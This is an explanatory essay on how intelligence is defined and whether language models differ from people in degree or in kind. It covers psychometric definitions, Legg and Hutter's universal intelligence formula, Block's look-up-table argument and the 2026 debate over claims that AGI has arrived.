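# What Intelligence Is, and Whether Machines and People Differ in Degree or in Kind

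## What do people disagree about when they define intelligence?

Intelligence is a loose name for a group of mental abilities that includes reasoning, learning, planning and solving problems. Psychologists have tested it in people since the early twentieth century, biologists look for it in animals, and computer scientists try to build it into machines, but they have never agreed on a definition. This matters more now that computer programs outscore most people on many hard examinations, because whether that makes them intelligent depends partly on the definition. People often confuse the question of definition with the separate question of whether such programs differ from people only in how much ability they have.

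People can agree about what is intelligent and still define intelligence differently, because they have different reasons for their judgment. An encyclopaedia contains more facts than any one person remembers, and a pocket calculator multiplies long numbers without error. A detective may have a poor memory and worse arithmetic, but she can walk into a house she has never seen, notice which details matter and work out who broke in. Almost everybody would call only the detective intelligent. Some would say this is because she looks for information, while the encyclopaedia only holds it. Others would say it is because she has a goal, because she can handle a case unlike her earlier ones, or because she thought of an explanation nobody had given her.

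What people count as intelligence has also changed over time. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter point out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that intelligence tests have often included memory and arithmetic, which people once regarded as hallmarks of the human mind. Cheap machines then became able to do both, and Legg and Hutter infer that our concept of intelligence changes as technology advances. This history can be read as people correcting a mistake about what intelligence is, or as people changing the definition whenever a machine met it.

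### The main families of definition

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and groups them by source. By content, most of them fall into about six families, which overlap a good deal.

Several dictionaries define intelligence as the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge, that is, to take in information (whatever reduces uncertainty about which of several possibilities is true) and use it. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon also included the knowledge a person already possesses, so an encyclopaedia would partly meet his definition because it contains knowledge.

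Other definitions are based on answering correctly. The psychologist Edwin Boring said that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems. A calculator does well by this standard, but only on arithmetic.

AI researchers more often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter's own definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they also expressed as a formula. The word "wide" matters most because it excludes calculators and chess programs.

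H. Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", so what counts is the ability to learn, and present skill is only a result of it. The AI researcher François Chollet later proposed a similar measure based on how efficiently a system gains new skills, given what it started with. Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, as a detective does with incomplete evidence and limited time. A program with unlimited time to try every possibility might reach the right answer without showing intelligence in Wang's sense.

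A smaller group of definitions includes creating something. Howard Gardner defines an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or to create products that some culture values, and G. D. Stoddard listed "the emergence of originals" among seven marks of intelligent activity.

Legg and Hutter think many of the definitions express the same idea in different words. They find three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it concerns success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to new goals and surroundings. This is a fair summary of the collection, but it leaves out creating something new. Legg and Hutter could reply that creativity is implicit in their definition, as they say of learning and understanding, because an agent needs it to succeed in many environments. That reply works only if creativity is a means to goals the agent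 already has. Someone who thinks the important part is coming up with the goal, or with a way of seeing the problem, will not accept it.

### What psychologists share

Psychologists asked panels of experts to define intelligence in 1921 and again in 1986. Jensen (1987), in *Psychometric g as a Focus of Concerted Research Effort*, compared the two sets of replies and found hardly any more agreement in the second. He wanted researchers to concentrate on the general factor instead, a single quantity that statistically accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across many tests.

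Psychologists come much closer to agreeing on which abilities count as intelligence. In 1994 *The Bell Curve*, a book on intelligence and class in the United States, set off a bitter public argument. In response, 52 professors signed a short statement in the *Wall Street Journal*. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Gottfredson drafted the statement and invited 131 experts to sign it. Of the 100 who replied in time, 48 declined, but only seven did so because they thought it misdescribed the mainstream. The signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than 52 similar definitions written independently would be, because the experts had only a few days to respond and could not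 change the wording.

The American Psychological Association responded to the same dispute by appointing a task force, whose members unanimously supported its report. The report, *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996), describes people as differing in their ability to understand complex ideas, adapt to the environment, learn from experience, reason, and overcome obstacles by thinking. Both lists include reasoning, understanding complex ideas, learning from experience and overcoming problems.

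Neither list mentions creativity, meaning the production of something both new and valuable. (Writers do not always say whether they mean new to its maker or new to history.) Gottfredson and her signatories say that intelligence tests do not measure creativity and are not designed to. Robert Sternberg, a member of the task force, regards this as a serious omission. As Neisser and colleagues describe his theory, intelligence has analytic, creative and practical aspects, and mainstream tests measure only the analytic one to any significant extent. Analytic problems arrive already formulated, with all the information needed and a single right answer. Practical problems require a person to notice the problem, work out what it is, and find the information needed to solve it. Most of the detective's problems are practical, whereas the calculator receives only analytic ones.

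The task force also reports some evidence that skill at complex reasoning can be unrelated to IQ scores. In a study of horse racing, the most skilled bettors reasoned with a model of as many as seven interacting variables, yet their success was not correlated with their IQ scores. But these bettors were experts, and expertise may be different from intelligence.

### Stored skill and fresh reasoning

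Raymond Cattell distinguished crystallized from fluid intelligence in papers of 1943 and 1963, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites as the origin of the distinction. Crystallized intelligence is stored knowledge and practised skill, while fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. A doctor uses crystallized intelligence to recognise a common rash at a glance, but she also needs fluid intelligence when a patient's symptoms fit nothing she has learned.

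Practice can make skill look like intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe two college students who practised repeating strings of digits for about 250 hours. They reached 68 and 82 digits, while a typical adult manages about seven. A tester who didn't know about the practice would have taken them for prodigies, but other research has found that training people on digits does not even improve their memory for letters. Gignac and Szodorai therefore define intelligence as the most a person can do to reach a goal that is new to them. They call knowing a subject well achievement, and mastering it expertise.

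Their distinction makes it hard to judge the intelligence of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train a language model to predict enormous quantities of text, and usually train it further to solve tasks and follow instructions. They then score it on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems, which Gignac and Szodorai liken to the separate parts of an IQ test. If the model's training text included a benchmark's questions, or very similar ones, a high score may reflect crystallized skill alone. For this reason, Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the systems of 2024 had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but much less evidence of intelligence.

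*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a milder position. Researchers had found a working mechanism inside a trained model for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The paper treats this as real understanding of the crystallized sort, but leaves open whether a model can find a new principle when it meets a new type of problem. Language models were mostly poor at that at the time. Both judgments predate the models of 2026, which do far better on unfamiliar tasks.

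### How to judge a definition

No experiment can show a definition to be false, so choosing one requires another standard. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses a standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced the same confusion over the word "probability". Carnap advised replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one suited to scientific work, and asking whether the replacement is satisfactory instead of whether it is true. He gave four requirements for the replacement.

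- **Similarity.** The new concept must fit most cases in which people used the old one. Time over 100 metres is easy to measure, but nobody means running speed by "intelligence". Some departure is allowable: zoologists took whales out of the category of fish, and science gained by it.
- **Exactness.** The wording must not shift its meaning between cases. Chen faults a dictionary that defines intelligence as understanding and learning well, because "understand" is as unclear as the word it should explain.
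- **Fruitfulness.** Scientists should be able to state laws and make predictions with the concept, as they do with temperature. Chen asks in practice whether researchers can afford to test for it, and whether a subject who does better in the test also does better outside it.
- **Simplicity.** This matters least, and mostly decides between definitions that are otherwise equally good.

The requirements conflict, and no familiar definition meets all of them well. IQ scores have been useful in studying people, but they only rank a person relative to other human test-takers. Infants and animals have no IQ scores, and engineers have built programs that solve IQ puzzles and little else. Defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems is closer to ordinary usage, but "complex" is inexact. Chen thinks the word is indispensable, because without it the definition would include slime moulds,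 which can find the shortest path through a maze. Chen also imagines a man who climbs inside an immensely strong and precise robot. He can now solve more problems than before, yet nobody would say that he has become more intelligent.

How much each requirement matters also depends on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that a definition meant to trigger safety measures early can tolerate false alarms, while one used to settle a contract or a legal dispute cannot.

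A sceptic may object that any precise definition of intelligence changes the subject. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a numerical measure, replies that this objection assumes a "real" intelligence that the definition misses, when there is no consensus on any such thing. This reply is incomplete, because people can agree about many cases without agreeing on a definition. A measure that ranked the encyclopaedia above the detective would fail on similarity to the ordinary concept, however exact it was.

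### One system, several verdicts

In September 2026 OpenAI released a language model named GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI means, roughly, a machine with the breadth of human mental ability. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test either.

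If intelligence is solving hard problems, Astra has a great deal of it. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. If intelligence is learning new skills efficiently, the best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the aim without instructions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, and 62.7% with the testers' standard software. Both scores are strong, but the choice of software made a large difference. The testers say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules and do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

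OpenAI's charter sets a different standard, doing most economically valuable work better than people. Scores in mathematics and puzzles cannot show whether a system meets it. Aguilera Briones found that whether the systems of 2024 and 2025 counted as AGI also depended on the standard. They could pass if the standard was beating an educated adult on many separate tasks, but they failed if it was matching that adult across the whole range of human abilities, because they were very poor at storing long-term memories.

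In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), the writer Ethan Mollick first defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He then judged Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. Because he stated his definition first, readers can tell whether they disagree with his definition or his evidence.

### Degree and kind

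Two systems differ in degree if one has more of the same abilities than the other, as a sharp detective does compared with a dull one. They differ in kind if one lacks something that it would not gain from more of its present abilities, as a calculator would not become a detective by getting faster. Whether people and language models differ in degree or in kind is a separate question from what intelligence is, although a person's definition of intelligence affects how they see that question.

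People disagree partly because they use different kinds of concept. Chen explains that Carnap distinguished concepts that sort things into classes (fish or not fish), concepts that rank them (warmer) and concepts that give them a number (temperature). Someone who uses "intelligent" to sort things will look for a dividing line and tend to find people on one side of it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues against treating intelligence as a threshold, and instead describes a space of many abilities in which a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model occupy different regions. There could still be gaps in this space, because some kinds of system might be unable to reach some regions however much they improve.

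The definition also affects whether machines and people seem to differ in degree or in kind. If intelligence is success at goals across many environments, every system gets some score, and it is natural to assume a difference in degree. Anyone who believes in a difference in kind then has to name goals that machines would never reach just by having more of their present abilities. If intelligence requires creating something new, a difference in kind is easier to state, because one can say that people create while machines only rearrange what already exists. That claim also needs an argument, since creativity might come in degrees, and machines might have a little of it or even a lot. John McCarthy, who defined intelligence in terms of goals, wrote that it occurs in "varying kinds and degrees" in people, many animals and some machines, and saw no conflict between the two words.

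*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that disputes over whether AI systems understand, like disputes over intelligence, come more from different assumptions about the criteria than from disagreement about evidence. It adds that clarifying the concepts cannot by itself determine whether the systems reason or understand. For example, someone who defines intelligence as creating new explanations still has to find out whether any machine has created one.

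## Is gathering information and giving right answers enough?

On the simplest view, finding things out and giving right answers is enough to make a system intelligent. People judge one another in roughly this way. Clients judge whether a lawyer understands contracts by asking her questions, not by examining her brain. If she keeps answering well, even when she could not have prepared, they conclude that she understands.

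### The case from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues apply this standard to language models in their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026), and conclude that the best models already have general intelligence. The four work at UC San Diego, in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. This requires breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance in them. A pocket calculator has depth in one field but no breadth. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think people can recognise clear cases without one.

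According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the university, its authors do not require a generally intelligent system to be perfect, master every task, work like a human brain or outdo people. Nobody is perfect or good at everything, so requiring either would rule out general intelligence in people too.

Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers of increasing difficulty. The first covers the Turing test, basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert tier, covers gold-medal olympiad results, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman tier, covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judge that the best models of early 2026 had passed the first two tiers, and they do not require the third, which very few people would pass.

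The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in a 1950 paper because he wanted a more definite question than whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real person. This is weak evidence on its own, because people are easy to fool. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a program of about 200 lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Chen and his co-authors agree that no single test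 is decisive, which is why they want evidence from several tiers.

They also answer the main objections to calling language models intelligent. One objection is that a model has no goals and acts only when asked, but they think the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that never speaks unprompted, would be intelligent. Another is that intelligence needs a body. They reply that people would credit an alien who talked to us by radio with intelligence, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his. A third is that language models lack a model of the world. They reply that having one only means being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Models do need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. Models also assert falsehoods with confidence, but so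 do people with false memories.

The chess example works only if intelligence is present ability, and anyone who defines it as the ability to learn will think the quicker master more intelligent. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner objected that Hawking had a body and aims of his own. Conner also finds it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, which the oracle never does. Daniel Story pointed out that the authors define general intelligence by what people can do, which includes controlling a body, but then call requiring a body a human-centred bias. They could avoid this inconsistency by leaving bodily tasks out of the definition. The oracle would still seem intelligent to most people, whether or not they would call it generally intelligent.

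### What a question is worth

The oracle already has the answers. Everybody else has to look for them, and some ways of looking are much better than others.

Suppose somebody has picked one item from a list of 1,048,576 and will answer only yes or no. A player who names the items one by one needs about half a million guesses on average. A better player asks whether the item is in the first half of the list, then keeps halving what remains. The first answer leaves 524,288 items, the second leaves 262,144, and the twentieth leaves only one, because 1,048,576 is 2 to the power of 20.

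Information theory puts a number on the difference. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a set of possibilities with probabilities p is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

in bits. The information gain from an answer is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. For 1,048,576 equally likely items, the entropy is 20 bits, and each halving question removes exactly one of them, whatever the answer. Naming a single item removes all 20 bits if the guess is right, but it is almost always wrong, and a "no" removes about a millionth of a bit. On average such a guess is worth 0.00002 bits. A halving question is worth nearly 50,000 times as much.

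*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with the rule of choosing whatever action has the greatest expected information gain. The rule makes sense even without a reward, because the knowledge may help with a later task. A doctor does something similar when she orders the test that best distinguishes between the plausible diagnoses.

Information gain measures how much more certain somebody has become, though, and certainty can be misplaced. Suppose a detective thinks it 90% likely that the gardener is guilty and 10% likely that the butler is, so her entropy is 0.47 bits. A forged letter then makes the two seem equally likely. Her entropy rises to 1 bit, so her information gain is minus 0.53 bits. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which uses information gain to train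 AI systems that look things up, distinguishes expected gain, which is never negative for a rational agent, from actual gain, which a misleading document can make negative. A more convincing forgery might make the detective completely certain of the wrong man, and her information gain would then be positive, at 0.47 bits.

The guessing game also begins with a complete list, which somebody had to draw up. If the chosen item is missing from the list, the halving questions lead just as quickly to a wrong item. A real detective has no such list. The culprit may be somebody she has not thought of, or there may have been no crime. If she gives a possibility a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it.

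### Agents that earn rewards only for learning

One solution is to put every possibility on the list. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed a theoretical agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. He called it a new model of intelligence and stressed that it needs no teacher. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter extended the idea to worlds that involve chance in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). In the version that interests them most, the agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

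The agent acts, observes some event e, and then changes the weight w of each hypothesis h according to how well h predicted e:

new w(h) = w(h) × P(e given h) / P(e)

Here P(e) is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by w. The agent's reward for the step is its information gain:

reward = H(w before e) − H(w after e)

Nothing else earns it any reward.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built small versions of knowledge-seeking agents and tested them in simulated mazes. In one maze, a single tile on a ten-by-ten grid gives a reward three times in four when the agent stands on it. The tile is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places, so the agent starts with 6.6 bits of uncertainty. If the first tile it tries gives nothing, the probability it assigns to that tile falls from 1% to about a quarter of 1%. When a tile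 gives a reward, the agent becomes certain of the location and gains all the remaining bits. A reward-seeking agent would then stay on the tile, but the knowledge-seeking agent has nothing more to learn there, so it wanders off at random.

Aslanides and his co-authors also ran a knowledge-seeking agent that was uncertain about the maze's walls and reward rates. It found a reward tile early, ignored it, and had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440. Agents rewarded for surprising observations did worse, because they can get stuck watching anything random, such as television static. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from pure noise, because noise favours no hypothesis over another.

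This agent is a much better candidate for intelligence than a player with a list. Orseau and colleagues show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which is what Chen and colleagues mean by having a model of the world. But its formula treats all uncertainty about its world alike. In the maze, it kept gaining information from tiles it had already visited by refining its estimates of how often they gave a reward. Such an agent might spend its time learning details that don't matter, so somebody has to decide which uncertainties are worth reducing.

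No computer can calculate exactly what the complete list predicts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that a program can approach the behaviour of a nearly optimal agent by repeatedly improving its answer. But nobody running the program would know when the answer had become good enough.

In practice, people still choose which hypotheses an agent considers. A six-by-six maze in which each tile is either wall or empty has 2³⁶ possible layouts, about 70 billion, and Aslanides and colleagues could not store them all. They chose smaller sets of hypotheses and found that an agent's behaviour depended strongly on which set they gave it. A list of every computable hypothesis would contain every good scientific theory that a computer could simulate, but only in the way that a list of all strings of letters contains every good poem.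 It is doubtful that picking a theory from such a list would count as creating one.

### Understanding as compression

The preference for short programs suggests another version of the view, that understanding something means compressing it. The first million square numbers take up more than ten million digits, but the short instruction "multiply each whole number by itself" reproduces them all and gives the next one too. Somebody who has found this instruction understands the sequence in a way that somebody who has memorised the digits may not. A truly random sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so there is nothing in it to understand.

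Hector Zenil of King's College London defends this idea in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) with an example from the history of science. Astronomers collected many positions of stars and planets, then found models that captured them in a few rules. Zenil's team turned the idea into a two-part test, in which a language model has to reduce data to their most important features and predict what comes next. As the researchers made the problems more complex, models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek did poorly, even when the type of problem stayed the same, and newer versions did worse than older ones. Zenil infers that the models patch together things they have seen before, and that their makers have tuned them to do well on tests designed around people.

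The scores are less damaging to language models than this sounds. Zenil measures them against a flawless system, which he thinks no human being could be, so a low score sets a model apart from people only if people do better. The models he tested are also older than those of late 2026. He credits language models with compressing much of humanity's knowledge into a very small system and with some very basic abstract reasoning. Before the study he doubted that pattern matching and more data could produce general intelligence, and he now thinks the people who believe this are more right than he expected. He does not credit language models alone with the recent successes in mathematics, because the systems involved also use software that follows explicit rules of logic.

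### The look-up table

A system that stored every answer separately would have compressed nothing. Block imagined such a machine to argue that right answers are not enough for intelligence.

Block first carefully states the opposing view, that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. The word "capacity" allows for intelligent people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid, and "whatever" rules out a system that does well only because its questioner asked easy questions. Block then imagines programmers who write out every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, perhaps always giving the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations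 that begin with those three lines, and so on. All its replies are sensible, so it has the capacity. Yet the programmers supplied all the wit and the machine only searches a list, so Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other board. He plays brilliantly, but the moves are the grandmasters' and are no evidence of his own ability.

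The table would have to be enormous. Using 27 symbols (the letters and a space), there are 27⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁷¹⁶, possible texts of 500 characters, a length of about a hundred words or half a minute of speech. Most of these texts would be gibberish, which Block's programmers would leave out. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that English carries about one bit of information per character. On that assumption, about 2⁵⁰⁰ texts would remain, or 10¹⁵⁰, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

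In 2026 the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the argument against Chen and his co-authors, in a comment on Daily Nous. He writes that a large enough table could do any task that involves typing, but nobody would call it intelligent, so general intelligence can't be defined as the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks. He also denies that treating people and machines differently is biased. When we infer intelligence from a person's answers, we rely on knowing that a human brain produced them without help from a phone. Similarly, shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but they should be more careful if they learn that many people are making convincing imitations.

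Shieber objects that no physical machine could work like this. Conversation carries about 17 bits a second, and each extra bit doubles the number of entries the table needs. Even a table that filled the universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a region far smaller than any known particle, could cover only 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as wide would add less than a second. The table must also reply in time, and because no signal travels faster than light, this reduces the limit to 27 seconds. At a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a table with a radius of one mile would cover less than six seconds.

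Maudlin thinks the table's size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that giving sensible answers and being intelligent are different things. He is right that intelligence can't be defined as giving right answers. If it could, the table would be intelligent wherever it could exist, and most people think it would not be. But giving right answers can still be good evidence of intelligence. Nothing in our universe could talk sensibly about any topic for an hour by looking up stored conversations, so a system that can hold such a conversation must be producing its replies from something far more compact than a table. Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

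Block doesn't rule out intelligent machines. He says a machine with general principles for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. He also accepts that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent. His argument rules out one kind of processing, and he admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" that intelligence requires. A language model differs from his imagined machine in the respect that matters most to him, because nobody wrote its replies in advance. But a model can still repeat passages from its training text, and his complaint about echoes would apply to those answers.

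*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's conversation would show its lack of intelligence without anyone looking inside. Every table runs out eventually, but a longer conversation would not always expose the machine, because Block can make the table cover a test of any fixed length, and a human life is also finite.

### Statistical approximation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, answered the *Nature* comment with two colleagues in a short letter to the same journal. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give the argument at greater length. They think that Chen and his co-authors have mistaken increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation for intelligence. (Other critics go further and deny that outputs alone can support any comparison between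 minds and machines.)

They first object to the definition. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that strong benchmark scores are a weaker standard, partly because companies can train their models for the test. This is a fair criticism of relying on scores. However, their example of the original standard is Legg and Hutter's definition, which concerns only how well an agent achieves its goals. A system that met it by statistical approximation would still be intelligent by that definition.

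Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, and could do it with photographs they had never seen. This does not show that pigeons can reason flexibly about other things, but the obvious way to find out whether they can is to give them other tasks, which means observing more of their behaviour.

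Their best evidence compares how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the material included warnings about the uncertainty. So the same verdict can come from different ways of judging. But here too, the difference appeared in the models' behaviour once the researchers looked at confidence as well as verdicts.

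Calling a system statistical does not settle whether it is intelligent, either. The knowledge-seeking agent only updates probabilities and chooses actions by them, and it comes to predict what would happen if it acted differently. Statistical training also produced the working mechanism for modular addition that researchers found inside a trained model. Anyone who thinks statistical systems cannot be intelligent should name something such systems cannot do.

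Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that language models lacked persistent goals, struggled with long chains of reasoning, coped badly with novelty and depended on people to set up and correct their work. GPT-6 Astra's later success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against the claim about novelty, but its much lower score with the testers' standard software supports the claim that models depend on what people build around them.

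They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of its definition. This seems right, since firms can also be slow to make use of a capable new employee.

The complaint about confidence is harder to answer. Chen and his co-authors are right that people also make confident mistakes, but as another commenter on Daily Nous observed, a philosophy professor can say roughly which of her answers are likely to be wrong. If a system sounds equally sure of everything, its users have to check every answer, however high its average score. Researchers can test for this by asking a model how sure it is of each answer and comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right.

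## Is intelligence success at goals or skill at learning?

Giving right answers is only one way to reach a goal. A fox also reaches one when it catches a rabbit. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this definition into a formula. It covers foxes, lawyers and chess programs. François Chollet and Pei Wang think this is the wrong thing to measure. They argue that intelligence lies in how a system copes with what it does not yet know, and that success is only a result of that.

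### From words to a formula

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) begins with an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. The reward can come from winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else a tester cares about, so this goal is less restrictive than it sounds. Rewards also let the tester set a goal for a dog, or for a machine that understands no language.

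In one of their examples, a player guesses before each toss of two 50-cent coins whether none, one or two will land heads. The player keeps both coins after a right guess and gets nothing after a wrong one. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head earns 50 cents a round on average, while always guessing two earns 25. But the coins may be unfair, and a good player will eventually notice this and change the guess.

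An agent's value in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Which of two agents collects more can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing how much weight to give the distant future by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much early and late successes are worth, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

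They still have to combine infinitely many environments into one score. The environments cannot all count equally, because infinitely many equal weights do not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter therefore weight each environment by its complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight is 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit halves it:

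Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate and that gives a total reward of at most 1. The result, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter want agents that favour simple hypotheses to do well on average, so simple environments have to count for more.

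By this formula Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very little intelligence, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table and usually repeats the action that brought the most reward. That program would be hopeless at chess but would gain a little reward in almost every environment.

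Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, mainly because it depends on K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces a given description would require running every shorter program to rule it out. Some programs never stop, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can identify all of them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that estimates can approach the true value but a practical test has to use an approximation. One way is to generate environments at random, score the agent in each, and weight the scores by the lengths of the programs that generated them.

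Legg and Hutter do not think this is a fault in the definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined it by a fixed list of checks instead, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed every check.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, just as the length of a recipe depends on the language it is in. Computer scientists call the chosen computer the reference machine. Suppose that agents A and B face only three environments (the numbers are invented). A scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, while B scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. On one reference machine the environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

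A: 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.5125

B: 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.5375

B is slightly more intelligent. Now somebody uses another reference machine, on which the shortest program for the middle environment is one bit longer. The complexities are 1, 3 and 3, and the weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8:

A: 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.4875

B: 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.425

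A is now clearly ahead, although neither agent's behavior has changed. The order would be certain to hold only if one agent did at least as well as the other in every environment.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They point out that changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, and they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as both machines are simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be if the machine is unusual. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights them as the formula does, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It therefore has the highest possible universal intelligence, provided that AIXI and the tester use the same reference machine.

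Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which one first action brings the agent the maximum reward forever and another brings it nothing forever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and all the others together 0.001. An agent that starts with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the unrewarded action scores below 0.001, however well or badly they do in other environments. If AIXI, the ideal agent, would take the unrewarded action, it gets almost the lowest possible intelligence score.

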